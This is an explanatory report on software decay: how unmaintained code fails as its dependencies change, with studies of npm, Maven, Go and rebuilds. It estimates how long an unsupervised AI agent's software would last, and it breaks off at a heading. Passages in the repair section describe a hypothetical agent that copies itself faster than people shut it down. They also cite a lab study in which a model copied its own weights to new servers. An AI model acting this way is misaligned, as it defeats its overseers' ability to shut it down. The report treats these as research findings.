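# How fast unmaintained software stops working, and how long an unsupervised AI agent's software would last

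## What it means for untouched software to stop working

Software decay occurs when software stops working even though its own code has not changed. Programmers also call it software rot or bit rot, half in jest, because stored code does not wear out. An intact copy of a program from 2016 still holds the same bits today. The program stops working because of changes in its stack, which is all the software and services it needs to run. Software decay affects anyone who keeps an old system going, as well as scientists who want to rerun an analysis from ten years ago. It also limits how long an AI agent could go on working with no human maintaining the software it runs on.

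A small Python package called XStatic-Angular-Schema-Form is a typical case. A package is a bundle of code that other programs can install and use. This one has almost no code of its own. It wraps a JavaScript library and adds only some metadata, according to the *XStatic Angular Schema Form* page on PyPI, the main public registry (download server) for Python packages. piwheels' *XStatic-Angular-Schema-Form* page lists a single release, from 4 May 2016. Ten years later, OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project, still used the package in its web dashboard.

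Python's installer, pip, builds many packages with a tool called setuptools. Version 82.0.0 of setuptools, released on 8 February 2026, removed a module named pkg_resources. Setuptools' *History* (2026) lists the removal and advises anyone who still needs the module to stay on older versions. The next day, Still (2026) reported failing builds to the OpenStack mailing list in *setuptools v82.0.0 breaks a bunch of things by removing pkg_resources*. The 2016 package has a line that loads pkg_resources, so with the module gone, the installation stopped with an error.

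The obvious repair, which Still tried, was to hold setuptools below version 82 in the main environment, but this failed too. The log shows version 81 installed there, but pip builds each package in a fresh temporary environment, where it had installed the newest setuptools. People eventually updated the package. OpenDev's *XStatic-Angular-Schema-Form* (2026) code page shows edits dated 11 February, and PyPI now offers a newer version. Computers that already had the package installed were unaffected as long as nobody upgraded setuptools on them.

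### Three kinds of decay

Engineers use "decay" and similar words for at least three processes, one of which concerns editing. In *Does Code Decay?* (1999), Eick, Graves and colleagues call code decayed when it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost and time of a change and the quality of the result. They had more than fifteen years of change records from a telephone switching system. In the subsystem they analysed, the chance that a change would touch more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. They attributed this to earlier changes, such as edits that cut across the original design and make later edits harder. Code that nobody edits mostly escapes this kind of decay, but tools that an agent patches for itself would not.

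Most engineers now use "software aging" to mean the gradual decline of a running process. Over days or months, the process fills up memory or fails to release files, until it slows down or crashes. Restarting it fixes the problem because the stored program is undamaged.

Environment decay is failure caused by changes in what software relies on, such as packages, tools and servers. Eick and colleagues distinguish it from their own subject, saying that software in an unchanging environment can function "essentially forever". Hinsen (2017), in *Sustainable software and reproducible research*, prefers the word "collapse" because he thinks "rot" blames the software, when the cause is a change in what it depends on. He describes scientific software as four layers, from bottom to top: operating systems and compilers, general scientific libraries such as NumPy, tools for one discipline, and scripts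 written for a single project. A change in any layer can break the layers above it, and the scripts are the most exposed because almost nobody maintains them.

Hinsen also discusses why the platforms that software depends on keep changing. Companies have commercial reasons to alter them, and security fixes lead to further changes in the software built on top. He is more critical of his own field, where he sees a widespread belief that stability is impossible anyway, so one more incompatible change does little harm. Whatever the mix of causes, environment decay mainly determines how long an untended program lasts, because nobody is editing the code and introducing faults, and a timer can restart a process that degrades as it runs.

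### Packages, versions and frozen copies

A dependency is a package that a program uses. Many dependencies are transitive, which means the program uses them only through another package. Applications often consist of more than 50% third-party code, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026), a study of a catalogue of open-source Android apps.

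Developers can request a dependency by exact version, by a range of versions, or as the latest version. Fixing the exact version is called pinning. A lockfile records the exact version of every package in the set, including transitive dependencies, so that a later installation picks up no updates. Pinning can still fail. The OpenStack pin covered the environment in which the software runs but not the one in which pip builds it. A pinned version also has to remain available for download. Some people cannot pin at all. In the forum thread *`pkg_resources` removal*, a packager for the Linux distribution Debian explains that a distribution has to either hold setuptools back for everyone or move everyone forward, and that many of the packages still using the old module have no maintainer.

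Semantic versioning is a convention for using version numbers to tell users what kind of change an update contains. A version has three numbers, as in 4.2.1. Developers raise the last for bug fixes, the middle one for additions that leave existing uses intact, and the first for a breaking change, meaning one that makes software using the package fail. A user who trusts the convention can accept every 4.x release and refuse 5.0.0. But the convention depends on developers judging correctly which changes are breaking. Setuptools followed it when removing pkg_resources, going from version 81 to 82, but this did not protect the 2016 package, because its developers had set no upper limit on the setuptools version. Nasiadka, in *horizon does not support setuptools 67.3.1*, blamed an earlier break in the same family of packages on a release whose number would normally suggest a bug fix rather than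 a breaking change.

An API (application programming interface) is the set of calls through which one program uses another. The other program may be a library on the same disk or, with a web API, a service on somebody else's computer. A user can keep a copy of a library but not of a service. Developers usually announce an interface's deprecation some time before withdrawing it. One OpenStack developer in Still's thread put the notice for pkg_resources at more than two years. Notice helps only if somebody reads it and edits the code. In March 2026, the Linux distribution Fedora still expected about 130 of its packages to stop building (*Setuptools 82+*, 2026).

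Container images are a common answer to these problems. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) describes an image as a snapshot of a filesystem that holds a program together with its libraries and settings. It runs in isolation on a host computer and uses only the core of the host's operating system, the kernel. An image is built from a recipe called a Dockerfile. The two decay in nearly opposite ways, though people often treat them as equivalent. A saved image keeps the files from the day it was made, while rerunning the Dockerfile usually means downloading packages again and getting whatever the registry offers now. A saved image is therefore close to a frozen stack, one whose files are all stored locally and never updated or reinstalled, but it doesn't freeze any remote services the program uses.

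### Four demands on old software

"It still works" can mean four things, and each asks more of the world than the one before.

The least demanding test of whether software still works is whether a program already running keeps running. This requires power, working hardware and any remote services the program calls. To restart, the program also needs its files, settings and passwords to be in place, and it must pass any startup checks, such as whether a certificate is still valid. Reinstalling it on a clean machine requires a registry or saved copy that can still supply compatible versions of every package. Rebuilding it from source also requires the source code, the compiler, and the build tools with all their dependencies.

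People do not always know which of these they are relying on. The OpenStack developers thought they were just installing a package, but pip was rebuilding it from source each time. The newer version on PyPI includes a wheel, Python's ready-built format, which pip can unpack without running setuptools. Remote services are another exception to the order. A program that only queries a web API cannot meet even the mildest demand once that API is withdrawn, however carefully its owner froze everything else.

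Studies also differ in what they count as success. Malka and colleagues call software rebuildable if its build process still finishes, functionally reproducible if the new copy contains the same components at the same versions, and bitwise reproducible if every bit matches. None of these checks requires running the program, so software that passes them can still crash on launch. Fedora warns of such failures in packages that load pkg_resources only when they run, which would be in addition to the 130. A successful build can also produce a different program. When Nanni and colleagues rebuilt the note-taking app Joplin, the result contained extra code, probably because the build tool had chosen another version of a file-compression library.

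A difference in bits between a rebuilt program and the original may mean very little. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt packages from the Nix software collection and sorted them into those that matched the original, those that built without matching, and those that did not build. About 15% of the mismatches came from a build date written into the file. For a scientist, a program still works if it gives the same numbers as before, and it can build and launch without doing so.

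### From a surviving share to a half-life

Studies usually give the share of old items that still work after some time. To compare them it helps to turn the share into a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something still working fails. If a share S still works after t years, and the hazard rate h has been constant, then

h = −ln(S) / t

and the half-life, the time after which half of the group has stopped working, is

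half-life = ln(2) / h, or about 0.693 / h.

The logarithm is needed because only programs that still work can fail. At a steady loss of 10% a year, ten of a hundred programs fail in the first year, and nine of the remaining ninety fail in the second.

If 80 of 100 hypothetical programs still work after two years, the hazard rate is −ln(0.8)/2 = 0.223/2, or about 0.11 a year, and the half-life is about 6.2 years. At that rate, about 33 of the programs would still work after ten years.

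When a program needs several things that fail independently, their hazard rates add up. If it needs all ten of its dependencies, and each has a hazard rate of 0.11 a year, the total is 1.1 a year and the half-life falls to about seven and a half months. Independence is a strong assumption, since one release of setuptools threatened 130 Fedora packages at once. When failures cluster like this, a program that needs all its dependencies will tend to last longer than the summed rate implies.

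The constant rate is an assumption too. Suppose 50 of the 100 programs never fail and the other 50 are fragile, with 20 of those failing within two years. The two-year survival figure is still 80%. But if the fragile programs keep failing at the same rate, about 54 programs still work after ten years instead of 33, and the group never reaches its half-life. Distinguishing these cases takes more than one measurement. Assuming a constant rate can also overestimate long-term survival, if few programs fail in their early years and many fail later when an old interface disappears.

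Counting programs that never worked makes decay look faster than it is. If 10 of the 100 programs were broken from the start and 72 work after two years, the half-life is 4.2 years when calculated from all 100, but 6.2 years when calculated from the 90 that once worked. This matters for surveys of public code, because much of that code may never have built on any machine but the author's. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) reports that 56.1% of sampled projects had at least one Dockerfile that would build. The rest include projects that failed because of build errors, unreachable repositories or timeouts. Without a record of which projects used to build, we can't use 56.1% as S in the formula.

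Nanni and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, the catalogue they studied, had already rebuilt once with matching bits. They rebuilt 83.7% of them. Yet this figure has no single t, because the sample is a snapshot of versions dating from September 2018 to February 2026 rather than a cohort, a group that researchers follow from a common starting point. The half-life is 3.9 years if t is one year, and about 29 years if t is the age of the oldest version.

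Splitting a snapshot by age helps, and Nanni and colleagues found that rebuilds fail more often for older releases. But the older apps may have been more fragile from the day they came out, because developers in 2018 used different tools and habits than developers in 2025. The same doubt applies to the Nix study, in which Malka and colleagues found that between 69% and 91% of packages matched bit for bit, with an upward trend across collections dating from 2017 to 2023. As Nanni and colleagues point out, that trend could mean that packages got better or that the older ones had decayed, and without test results from the time nobody can tell how much each contributed.

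Testing the same items twice avoids this problem, and F-Droid seems to have done so unintentionally. On a single day in 2021, it retested 4,878 app versions. In the new results, no app from before 2018 was still reproducible. Nanni and colleagues suspect that part of this drop came from an update to the checking tools, which may have wrongly failed the older apps.

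## Three views of how long an untended system lasts

Programmers disagree about how long an untended system would last. Some expect it to fail within a couple of years because everything it depends on keeps changing. Others think a system left completely alone has little reason to fail. A third possibility is that a system with an AI agent could repair itself. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different systems in mind.

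### Everything underneath keeps moving

A commenter on the blog post *Does code rot over time?* complained, "Write anything, and in two years it will stop working", and blamed short-lived frameworks and deprecated interfaces.

The best argument for such a short life is the number of parts a program depends on. Hinsen told the magazine Chemistry World that one of his old Python scripts depends, directly or indirectly, on 200 packages, all of which have changed over time. If, for illustration, each package had a hazard rate of 0.01 a year, its half-life would be 69 years. But the script needs all 200, so if they failed independently, the script's hazard rate would be 2 a year and its half-life about four months.

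In *Sustainable software and reproducible research*, Hinsen compares software developers to people who own houses in an earthquake zone. They can accept that the house won't last, repair it after each tremor, build it to withstand shaking, or build on stable ground. Homeowners mostly choose the last two options, and developers the first two. Nobody repairs an untended system, and Hinsen also rules out the third option because he knows of no proven way to make a program withstand changes in what it depends on. The remaining choices are to accept a short life or to build on stable foundations, which he says are hard to find and come with unpleasant restrictions.

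Hinsen doesn't say how long "short" is, and he doesn't think all software is equally fragile. He points out that banks have kept their COBOL programs running for decades. On his blog, he asks why 40-year-old Fortran code is easier to run than ten-year-old Python code. If he is right, age alone is a poor guide to whether a program still works.

An older argument is that a program can stay correct and still stop being useful. Parnas, in *Software Aging* (1994), imagines a computer scientist objecting that a program is a piece of mathematics, so if it is correct today it will be correct in 100 years. He calls this "true but not really relevant". He says programs age when their owners fail to keep up with changing needs, and also when people who don't understand the design change the program, which he calls "ignorant surgery". His example of the first is a program he built in 1960, which would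 still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but which nobody would want to use. Under Meir Lehman's similar law of continuing change, from the 1970s, a program in real-world use becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it.

Parnas's 1960 program is still in working order, but its hardware and its users are gone. Whether that matters for an AI agent depends on what the agent does. An agent that sorts files on its own disk can ignore rising expectations, but one that sells a service to pay for its server could run out of money if it doesn't meet them, even while all its code still works.

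A commenter in the forum thread *Why "collapse" (not "rot") is the way to think about software problems* also objected to Hinsen's earthquake image. The commenter wrote that the ground had never shifted, since the old versions still worked, and that "we choose to shift to new ground when that ground poses advantages". Hinsen replied that computational scientists share source code, list its dependencies with no version or only a minimum, such as "2.3 or higher", and regularly update everything on their machines. Both can be right, since they are describing people with different habits.

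### Code that nobody changes does not break

In *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), on his blog Joel on Software, the programmer Joel Spolsky ridiculed the idea that source code rusts. Old code, he wrote, "doesn't acquire bugs just by sitting around on your hard drive". He was arguing against companies that throw out working programs and start again. Old code has had years of use and testing, and many of its ugly parts are bug fixes. A system that nobody touches keeps those fixes. On this view, systems break when they are updated or reinstalled, and a system left alone should keep working.

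Researchers who study Nix, a tool for building and installing packages, want old software to still work when it's reinstalled, too. In *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024) call a build environment reproducible in time if people can still recreate it exactly years later. Nix treats a package as the output of a function whose inputs are the source code, the build instructions and every dependency. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from those inputs and puts it in the name of the package's folder. Installing a new version of a library therefore doesn't overwrite the version an old program uses.

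Malka and colleagues rebuilt nearly every package in a six-year-old collection this way. However, they took each package's dependencies ready-made from the Nix project's online cache, as Malka confirmed in reply to a developer in *Rebuildling software years later* (2024). *Adventures on the quest for long-term reproducible deployment* (2024), a post from the developers of Guix, a similar tool, reports that the Nix project had seriously considered trimming this 20-year archive because of the cost. Guix made no promise about how long it would keep its own binaries. So an old system that relies on either project for reinstallation may not need its own maintainer, but it still needs people to maintain the archive.

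Without ready-made binaries, people have to rebuild the old packages from source. The Guix developers tried this with software from 2019 and ran into what they call time traps, builds that fail after a certain date. For example, the encryption library OpenSSL came with tests that used certificates that had since expired. Some versions of Python also would not build on certain newer Intel processors. The developers got past these problems by building inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with its clock set to January 2020 and an older model of processor. In emails with a Guix user, Hinsen described similar trouble with newer processors but thought missing source code was the main obstacle.

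The Guix developers aim to bring back software from years ago, and they leave software from decades ago to archivists. But most of the problems they describe affect people who rebuild software. A frozen stack already contains the built files, so its owner never runs the tests that run during a build.

Even a saved container image normally relies on the host computer's kernel, which it doesn't include. The case for durability is unusually strong for the Linux kernel. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has for about two decades enforced a rule that a new kernel must not break anything its users rely on. The Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions*, which collects his statements on the rule up to February 2026, quotes him as wanting people to "upgrade the kernel and never have to worry about it". When a change breaks somebody's setup, kernel developers must fix or undo the change,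 even if the old behaviour was a bug. Torvalds once reverted a change that worked as intended, because it had exposed a fault elsewhere and spoiled one user's upgrade. The kernel also still prints zeros in place of some statistics it no longer keeps, so that old programs can keep reading the list.

The rule has exceptions, including serious security holes and decades-old hardware. A more important limit for an untended system is that Torvalds counts something as a regression only if a user notices it. He may let a breakage stand if nobody reports it for years and most people have come to rely on the new behaviour. If nobody watches a system, nobody will report its breakages unless an agent on it does. Torvalds also says that the kernel is "special" in this respect, and setuptools' removal of pkg_resources shows how differently other projects treat their users.

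*Does code rot over time?* describes reopening two software projects that had seen no meaningful work for about a decade. Rhino Mocks, which creates stand-ins for parts of a program during testing, could still be built and tested with a single command. But it failed when used with the current version of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, because it relied on low-level features that had changed. ALICE, which checks whether databases and similar programs keep their data intact through a crash, needed moving from Python 2 to Python 3, which was fairly easy. The harder problem was that ALICE works by monitoring the requests that programs make to the kernel, and Linux had since added new kinds of request.

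Two projects provide only anecdotal evidence, but they fit the argument quite well. Rhino Mocks worked in its old setting and failed in a new one. ALICE is a harder case because the kernel rule does not help it. Even if old requests keep working, ALICE will become outdated because it examines other people's programs, and those programs have changed. An agent that reads websites or handles other people's files has a similar problem.

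### Repair can outrun decay

If an agent can fix its own software, it may not matter much that the software keeps breaking. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They describe a possible future agent that earns its own money, copies itself between cloud providers and rewrites its own code. They expect platform policies and APIs to change. The agent responds by observing its own performance, proposing, testing and deploying an update, then monitoring the result and rolling the update back if things get worse.

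Qu and colleagues give a condition for surviving shutdowns, which is that the agent must start new copies faster than other people take them down. A similar condition for upkeep is easy to write. Suppose b breaks arrive each year, any of which would stop the agent if it stayed unfixed, and the agent repairs a share p of them in time. The hazard rate for the whole system is then

h = b × (1 − p).

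With ten breaks a year and no repairs, the half-life is about 25 days. If the agent fixes 90% of the breaks, the half-life rises to about eight months, and at 99% it reaches almost seven years. These inputs are invented, but they show why a small difference in reliability matters so much. The decay rate still matters too, because cutting the number of breaks tenfold would help exactly as much as going from 90% to 99%. The claim that repair matters more therefore depends on a further assumption, that agents can improve by large factors while the pace of outside change stays roughly the same.

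Some breaks also leave the agent unable to make repairs. An agent whose language model runs on a company's servers can't work out why the model has stopped responding, because it needs the model to reason. Breaks of this kind limit how long the agent can last, however good it is at repairs.

Repairs can also cause new breaks. If each repair causes r new breaks on average, one outside change leads to 1/(1 − r) repairs in total, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the agent never catches up. Parnas reports that observers in the early years of the industry documented systems in which each correction introduced more than one new error on average. Torvalds justifies his rule with a similar history, an "endless dance" of fixing two bugs and adding one. Testing and rollback are meant to keep r low, but Qu and colleagues themselves call reliable self-modification an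 open problem, because attempts at self-improvement can damage things that used to work.

Research on AI systems escaping human control covers shutdown more than upkeep. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat persistence as a system's ability to keep operating despite attempts to shut it down, for example by copying itself to new hardware. They judged in February 2026 that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In one laboratory study, however, a model copied what it treated as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers.

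That judgement is quickly going out of date, because Bengio and colleagues also reported that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months, on average, since 2019. The length of a single task may also be the wrong measure for upkeep. If a system needs an hour-long repair every few weeks, the agent has to notice each fault and complete an hour's work, many times over.

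People still did much of this work in an experiment that began in spring 2026. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, each with its own memory and budget. Humans created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. No agent earned enough to keep running after its starting money ran out, so the researchers moved them to an allowance of $15 a day. The first income any agent earned for itself was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of essays around the twelfth week. Masumori and colleagues don't count the repairs, and they kept altering the system as it ran, so the experiment can't be used to estimate b or p. It does show that a long run is weak evidence of self-maintenance if people are fixing things in the background.

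### Four questions that divide the views

How long a system lasts depends partly on whether its stack ever has to be reinstalled. Hinsen's scientists reinstall and update all the time, while Spolsky's old code stays on a disk. An agent's software might also stay in place until a disk failed or a cloud server was retired, which would force the agent to move. The agents that Qu and colleagues describe treat every computer as disposable. This protects them from shutdown, but it exposes them to package changes whenever they set up a new copy by downloading its parts rather than copying a complete saved image.

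All six OpenLife agents depended on other companies' servers. Five used models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and only one used a model running locally. All six also posted on X and talked through Discord. Preserving the local files of such a system protects only part of what it needs.

A frozen stack will eventually stop working even if no package ever changes, because hardware wears out and certificates expire. Programs can also contain dates that cause failures. The Guix developers found that an old version of OpenJDK, a widely used version of Java, failed to build because its currency data was more than ten years out of date. A frozen stack could outlast most uses for it if such failures typically take decades to arrive, but freezing everything else gains very little if a certificate expires after a year.

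Testing whether an agent can fix a program it has been told is broken measures only part of its ability to repair breaks as fast as they arrive. Masumori and colleagues found that a model that competently solves a problem it is given is "markedly weaker" at finding the problems that threaten its own survival. An untended agent would have to find those problems itself, often when the only sign is a tool that has started returning slightly wrong results.

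## How often new package versions break the software that uses them

Most new package releases don't break the programs that install them. In *I depended on you and you broke me*, Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2021) looked for the ones that do by running old releases of packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, and tracing each failure to its cause. One failure began with terser, a tool that shrinks JavaScript files.

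### From a library release to a failing test

In version 4.3.0, terser's developers changed a default setting, which made the tool put an extra pair of parentheses around some functions in the code it produced. The parentheses don't change what that code does. Under semantic versioning, upgrading from 4.2.1 to 4.3.0 should not have broken any software that used terser.

A website build tool called assetgraph-builder uses terser indirectly, through a package called assetgraph, whose developers had requested terser "^4.0.0". The caret, npm's default, accepts any version from 4.0.0 up to but not including 5.0.0. So when Venturini and colleagues installed version 7.0.0 of assetgraph-builder, npm fetched terser 4.6.10, which still had the new setting. One of assetgraph-builder's tests searched the output for an exact piece of code, couldn't find it because of the parentheses, and failed. The developers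 later rewrote the test to accept the code with or without the parentheses.

Only a test had failed, and a website built with the new terser would probably have worked. But any program that relied on the old text would have broken for the same reason.

A change can also take years to break anything. In November 2015, the developers of ember-cli-qunit changed the type of object that one of its functions returned, and nothing broke. In August 2018, the developers of another package, broccoli-plugin, fixed a bug by making the package check its inputs more strictly. The type of object introduced in 2015 failed the new check, and a third package that had both among its dependencies would no longer install.

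### Breakage in npm and Maven

Venturini and colleagues randomly sampled 384 of the roughly 410,000 npm packages that had tests and a public code repository. In each package's history up to April 2020, they identified the releases in which at least one dependency had changed. For each release, they restored the source code, chose a version of Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) to suit its date, and ran the installation and the tests. They counted a release as working if both finished without an error.

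Of the 3,230 releases the researchers ran, 1,276 failed. They read the logs by hand and attributed 450 of these failures, or 13.9% of the releases, to changes in dependencies. The 450 came from 45 packages, 11.7% of the packages sampled. Problems in the packages themselves caused slightly more failures, 479.

The 11.7% is the share of packages that a dependency broke in at least one release. The packages' histories differ greatly in length, so the figure can't be used in the half-life formula. It could also leave out breaks that began and ended between two releases.

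Venturini and colleagues grouped the 450 failures into 64 cases, and 57.8% of the cases started in an indirect dependency, as with terser. Their method may exaggerate that share by giving indirect dependencies more time to change. They set each package's direct dependencies to the versions current when the package was released, but apparently let npm select indirect ones from all the versions available in 2020.

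In *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild*, Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues studied a case closer to neglect, in which a project has fallen behind and then updates its dependencies. They copied Java projects from GitHub in June 2021 and kept 18,415 artifacts (the units that the build tool Maven produces) that compiled. These artifacts had 142,355 direct dependencies, of which 71.6% were out of date. They updated the outdated ones one at a time to the latest stable version and recompiled. Compile errors followed 11.58% of the updates they managed to apply. When they instead went through the releases one by one, compile errors followed 4.35% of the steps.

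"Works" here means only that the code compiles. The 11.58% excludes another 9% or so of the updates, which failed without a compile error. In the ones that Jayasuriya and colleagues checked, Maven couldn't find a package or had trouble with its configuration. Some of these failures were side effects of updating by script, but an untended system can't get past a failed build, whatever the cause.

On the other hand, the 4.35% may overstate the risk of an average step. It seems to include only the steps that led up to a failure, leaving out those of dependencies that reached the latest version without trouble.

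Changes in indirect dependencies were the most common cause in Maven, at 20.36% of the errors that Jayasuriya and colleagues examined by hand. This is well below the npm figure, perhaps because Maven projects usually name exact versions, so an indirect dependency changes only when somebody updates a package that depends on it. Even so, 61% of the artifacts called code from packages they had not declared as dependencies, and those packages can disappear when a direct dependency stops using them.

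Some programs also use a library's internal APIs, which its developers mark as not for outside use. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, reports that about 4.8% of programs that use Maven libraries do this. These programs' updates fail 20.6% of the time.

### How often "safe" releases break the promise, and why

Only three of the 64 npm cases began with a major release, the kind that semantic versioning reserves for breaking changes. Minor and patch releases accounted for 28 each. Major releases were rare partly because npm's default version range excludes them, but many releases that were supposed to be safe still broke the software that used them.

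Chen and colleagues report two studies of Maven packages. In one, 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases contained at least one breaking change. In the other, the figure was about 20% for minor and patch releases combined, and it fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found breaking changes in 28.6% of minor and patch upgrades to libraries written in Go. The monthly rate fell from 36.3% in September 2018 to 7.8% in March 2023. However, it mostly stayed between 17.5% and 26% before falling steeply in the last seven months, so the low final figure may be temporary.

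Maintainers make most breaking changes to tidy up a library's interface or code. In a study of 59 breaking changes in Java libraries, 53% were meant to simplify an interface or make the code easier to maintain, and 32% made room for new features. In a study of 1,519 breaking changes on npm, maintainers wanted to improve an interface's design in 62% of cases, to remove redundant code in 31%, and to improve names in the rest. Chen and colleagues found no replication of either study. If the pattern holds, a mature library that already does everything its users want can still break their software, because its maintainers can still find things to tidy.

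Fixing bugs was the least common motive, but it also breaks software, because somebody will eventually depend on anything a library observably does, including its bugs. Programmers call this Hyrum's law.

### Many breaking changes, few broken programs

Most updates go smoothly, even though a fifth or more of supposedly safe releases contain a breaking change. One reason is that programs use only a small part of each library. Chen and colleagues found that, on average, 87% of the public methods in Maven libraries are never called by other libraries. Another reason is that developers often don't update, and in one study they ignored 69% of new releases. In Pharo, a smaller programming language, API changes potentially affected 61% of client systems, but only 5% reacted.

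An unmaintained program that installs every update automatically has the first protection but not the second. Surveys of broken clients therefore probably understate its risk, because they include many programs whose developers avoided breakage by keeping the old versions.

The same puzzle is more pronounced in the Go data. Li and colleagues collected 124,532 library versions from GitHub and wrote a tool to compare the public parts of each version with those of the one before. It found 363,428 breaking changes. Only 3.1% of them touched anything that a client program used, but those changes affected 33.3% of client programs.

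The first percentage is a share of changes and the second is a share of programs, so they can differ widely: a library's developers might remove thirty functions that nobody calls and alter one that thousands of programs rely on. The 33.3% is based on 151,589 clients that depended on a library just before a minor or patch upgrade containing a breaking change, so it leaves out Go programs whose libraries had no such upgrade. The data include only 23,929 client projects, so many of the 151,589 must be different versions of the same project.

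Li and colleagues also didn't run any of these programs. They counted a program as affected if it used something that had changed. For 37% of the affected programs, this was only the value of a constant, and such a change may well do no harm. So a third of the programs might have broken if they had taken the upgrade.

Comparing code or compiling it misses another kind of break, in which a function keeps its name and inputs but behaves differently. In the npm study of 1,519 changes, 68% were of this kind. Chen and colleagues give an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Between versions 0.21 and 0.22, its developers changed the default value of one setting, and the accuracy of a model that relied on the default rose from 0.05 to 0.82 with no error message. A change that lowered accuracy would also give no error message, and a program whose results nobody checked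 would keep producing wrong answers.

### What the rates mean for a program that keeps updating

None of these studies gives a yearly rate, because that depends on how often a program installs new versions. As a rough illustration, suppose a program has ten direct dependencies, each with four new releases a year, and installs every release. If each update had a 4.35% chance of breaking the program, it would break 1.7 times a year on average and have a half-life of about five months. Refusing major versions would avoid the 58% of breaks that Jayasuriya and colleagues traced to them, and would extend the half-life to almost a year.

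The accuracy of the half-lives depends on the guess about how often new releases come out. The risk of a compile error per step is probably lower than 4.35%, but silent changes in behaviour would add to the total risk.

Some breaks also go away without any help from the program's owner. In 32 of the 64 npm cases, the developers of the package that caused the break fixed it, typically within seven days. In another 12, the developers of a package between that one and the broken one fixed it, typically within four days. In these 44 cases (69%), a neglected program could have recovered at its next installation if its version ranges allowed the fixed version. When the broken package's own developers had to fix the break themselves, they took a median of 134 days.

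### Pinning, and the versions that pile up

A lockfile prevents nearly all of these breaks, but the installed versions fall further behind the newest ones. Researchers call this gap version lag, and it does no harm to a program that can keep using the versions it has.

The cost comes due if the program ever has to catch up. Each outdated dependency in the Maven study had an 11.58% chance of failing to compile after a jump to the latest version. For a program with ten of them, the chance that at least one jump fails is

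1 − (1 − 0.1158)^10 = 0.71

if the failures are independent. Moving each dependency forward by a single version would carry a risk of 0.36 at most.

A program that skips versions meets no more breaks in total than one that takes every release, and it avoids some that developers fixed before the jump. But after a long pause the breaks arrive together, which makes it harder to tell which change caused which failure. In 87% of the failed Maven updates, the build first failed with a version earlier than the latest. The person or agent making the repair may have to search through years of releases to find that version.

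### When a program cannot stay pinned

Sometimes the old version is no longer available. In the npm study, 261 releases (8.1%) failed because a package had disappeared from the registry or because a dependency relied on an outside service that had shut down. Venturini and colleagues don't separate the two causes. Each such loss broke every release of the package it affected, so the 261 failures may come from a fairly small number of packages. A lockfile would not have prevented these failures, although a local copy would have helped with the missing packages.

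CRAN, the main registry for the statistical language R, regularly tests its packages and has a policy of archiving those whose maintainers don't correct errors in time. The source files of archived packages stay online, but R's ordinary installation command no longer finds them. A script can still fetch an archived file by naming it directly, so archiving mostly affects programs whose owners didn't plan for it.

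Programming languages also drop old parts. Python 3.13, released in October 2024, removed 19 outdated modules from its standard library, the collection of modules supplied with the language. A program that uses one of them still runs on an older Python, but pinning its packages doesn't keep it working on Python 3.13 or later. An agent that has to move to a new server could easily end up with one of these newer versions.

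### Packages that nobody maintains

A forced update also requires a newer version to exist. Miller (2026), in *Supporting the Sustainable Use of Open Source Software*, looked for abandonment among 28,100 npm packages that had been downloaded 10,000 or more times in at least one month. Miller counted a package as abandoned if its developers had said so, or if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years of none. By this definition, 4,108 of the packages (15%) were abandoned between 2015 and 2020.

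If abandonment was spread evenly over the six years, that is a hazard rate of about 0.026 a year, or a half-life of 26 years. In a program with 50 such dependencies, one or two would be abandoned each year. The true rate is probably higher, because the activity test needed two years of data on either side of an abandonment and so could only detect packages abandoned in the middle of the period.

Version lag doesn't show whether development has stopped, because anyone with the last release of an abandoned package has a lag of zero forever. In *MALTA*, Panter and Eisty (2026) therefore distinguish lag that an update can fix from lag that will remain because nobody is working on the package. They scored 11,047 Debian packages, mainly on recent code changes and on how promptly maintainers handled proposed ones. Of the 9,918 that looked up to date, 62.2% scored as high risk.

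This figure can include packages that have not been abandoned. Panter and Eisty found no earlier history of code changes for 27.7% of their sample and treated these packages as inactive for ten years. A finished program that needs no changes can also score as badly as an abandoned one. Owners had formally archived the repositories of only 5.7% of the packages.

A package doesn't stop working when its maintainers abandon it, and it releases no new breaking changes. Abandonment makes little difference if the whole software stack is frozen. Programs that reinstall their dependencies are at risk, because nobody updates the abandoned package when something it depends on changes, as when setuptools dropped pkg_resources.

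Even developers who are still active rarely remove abandoned packages. Miller followed 2,288 GitHub projects that depended directly on an abandoned package and found that only 18% had removed it by September 2023, after 13.5 months on average. At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove the package if its developers had announced that they were stopping. An agent could easily check for such announcements, but it would find it harder to tell whether a package without one was finished or its developers had stopped without saying so.

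## How much old software can still be rebuilt

Rebuilding an old program requires the old versions of the software it depends on, along with suitable compilers and build tools. Researchers have tried to rebuild old software in bulk, with success rates ranging from 30% to more than 99%. Age explains little of this variation. The highest rates came from some of the oldest software, which differed from the rest in that somebody had kept everything the builds needed.

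### Java projects in 2014 and 2020

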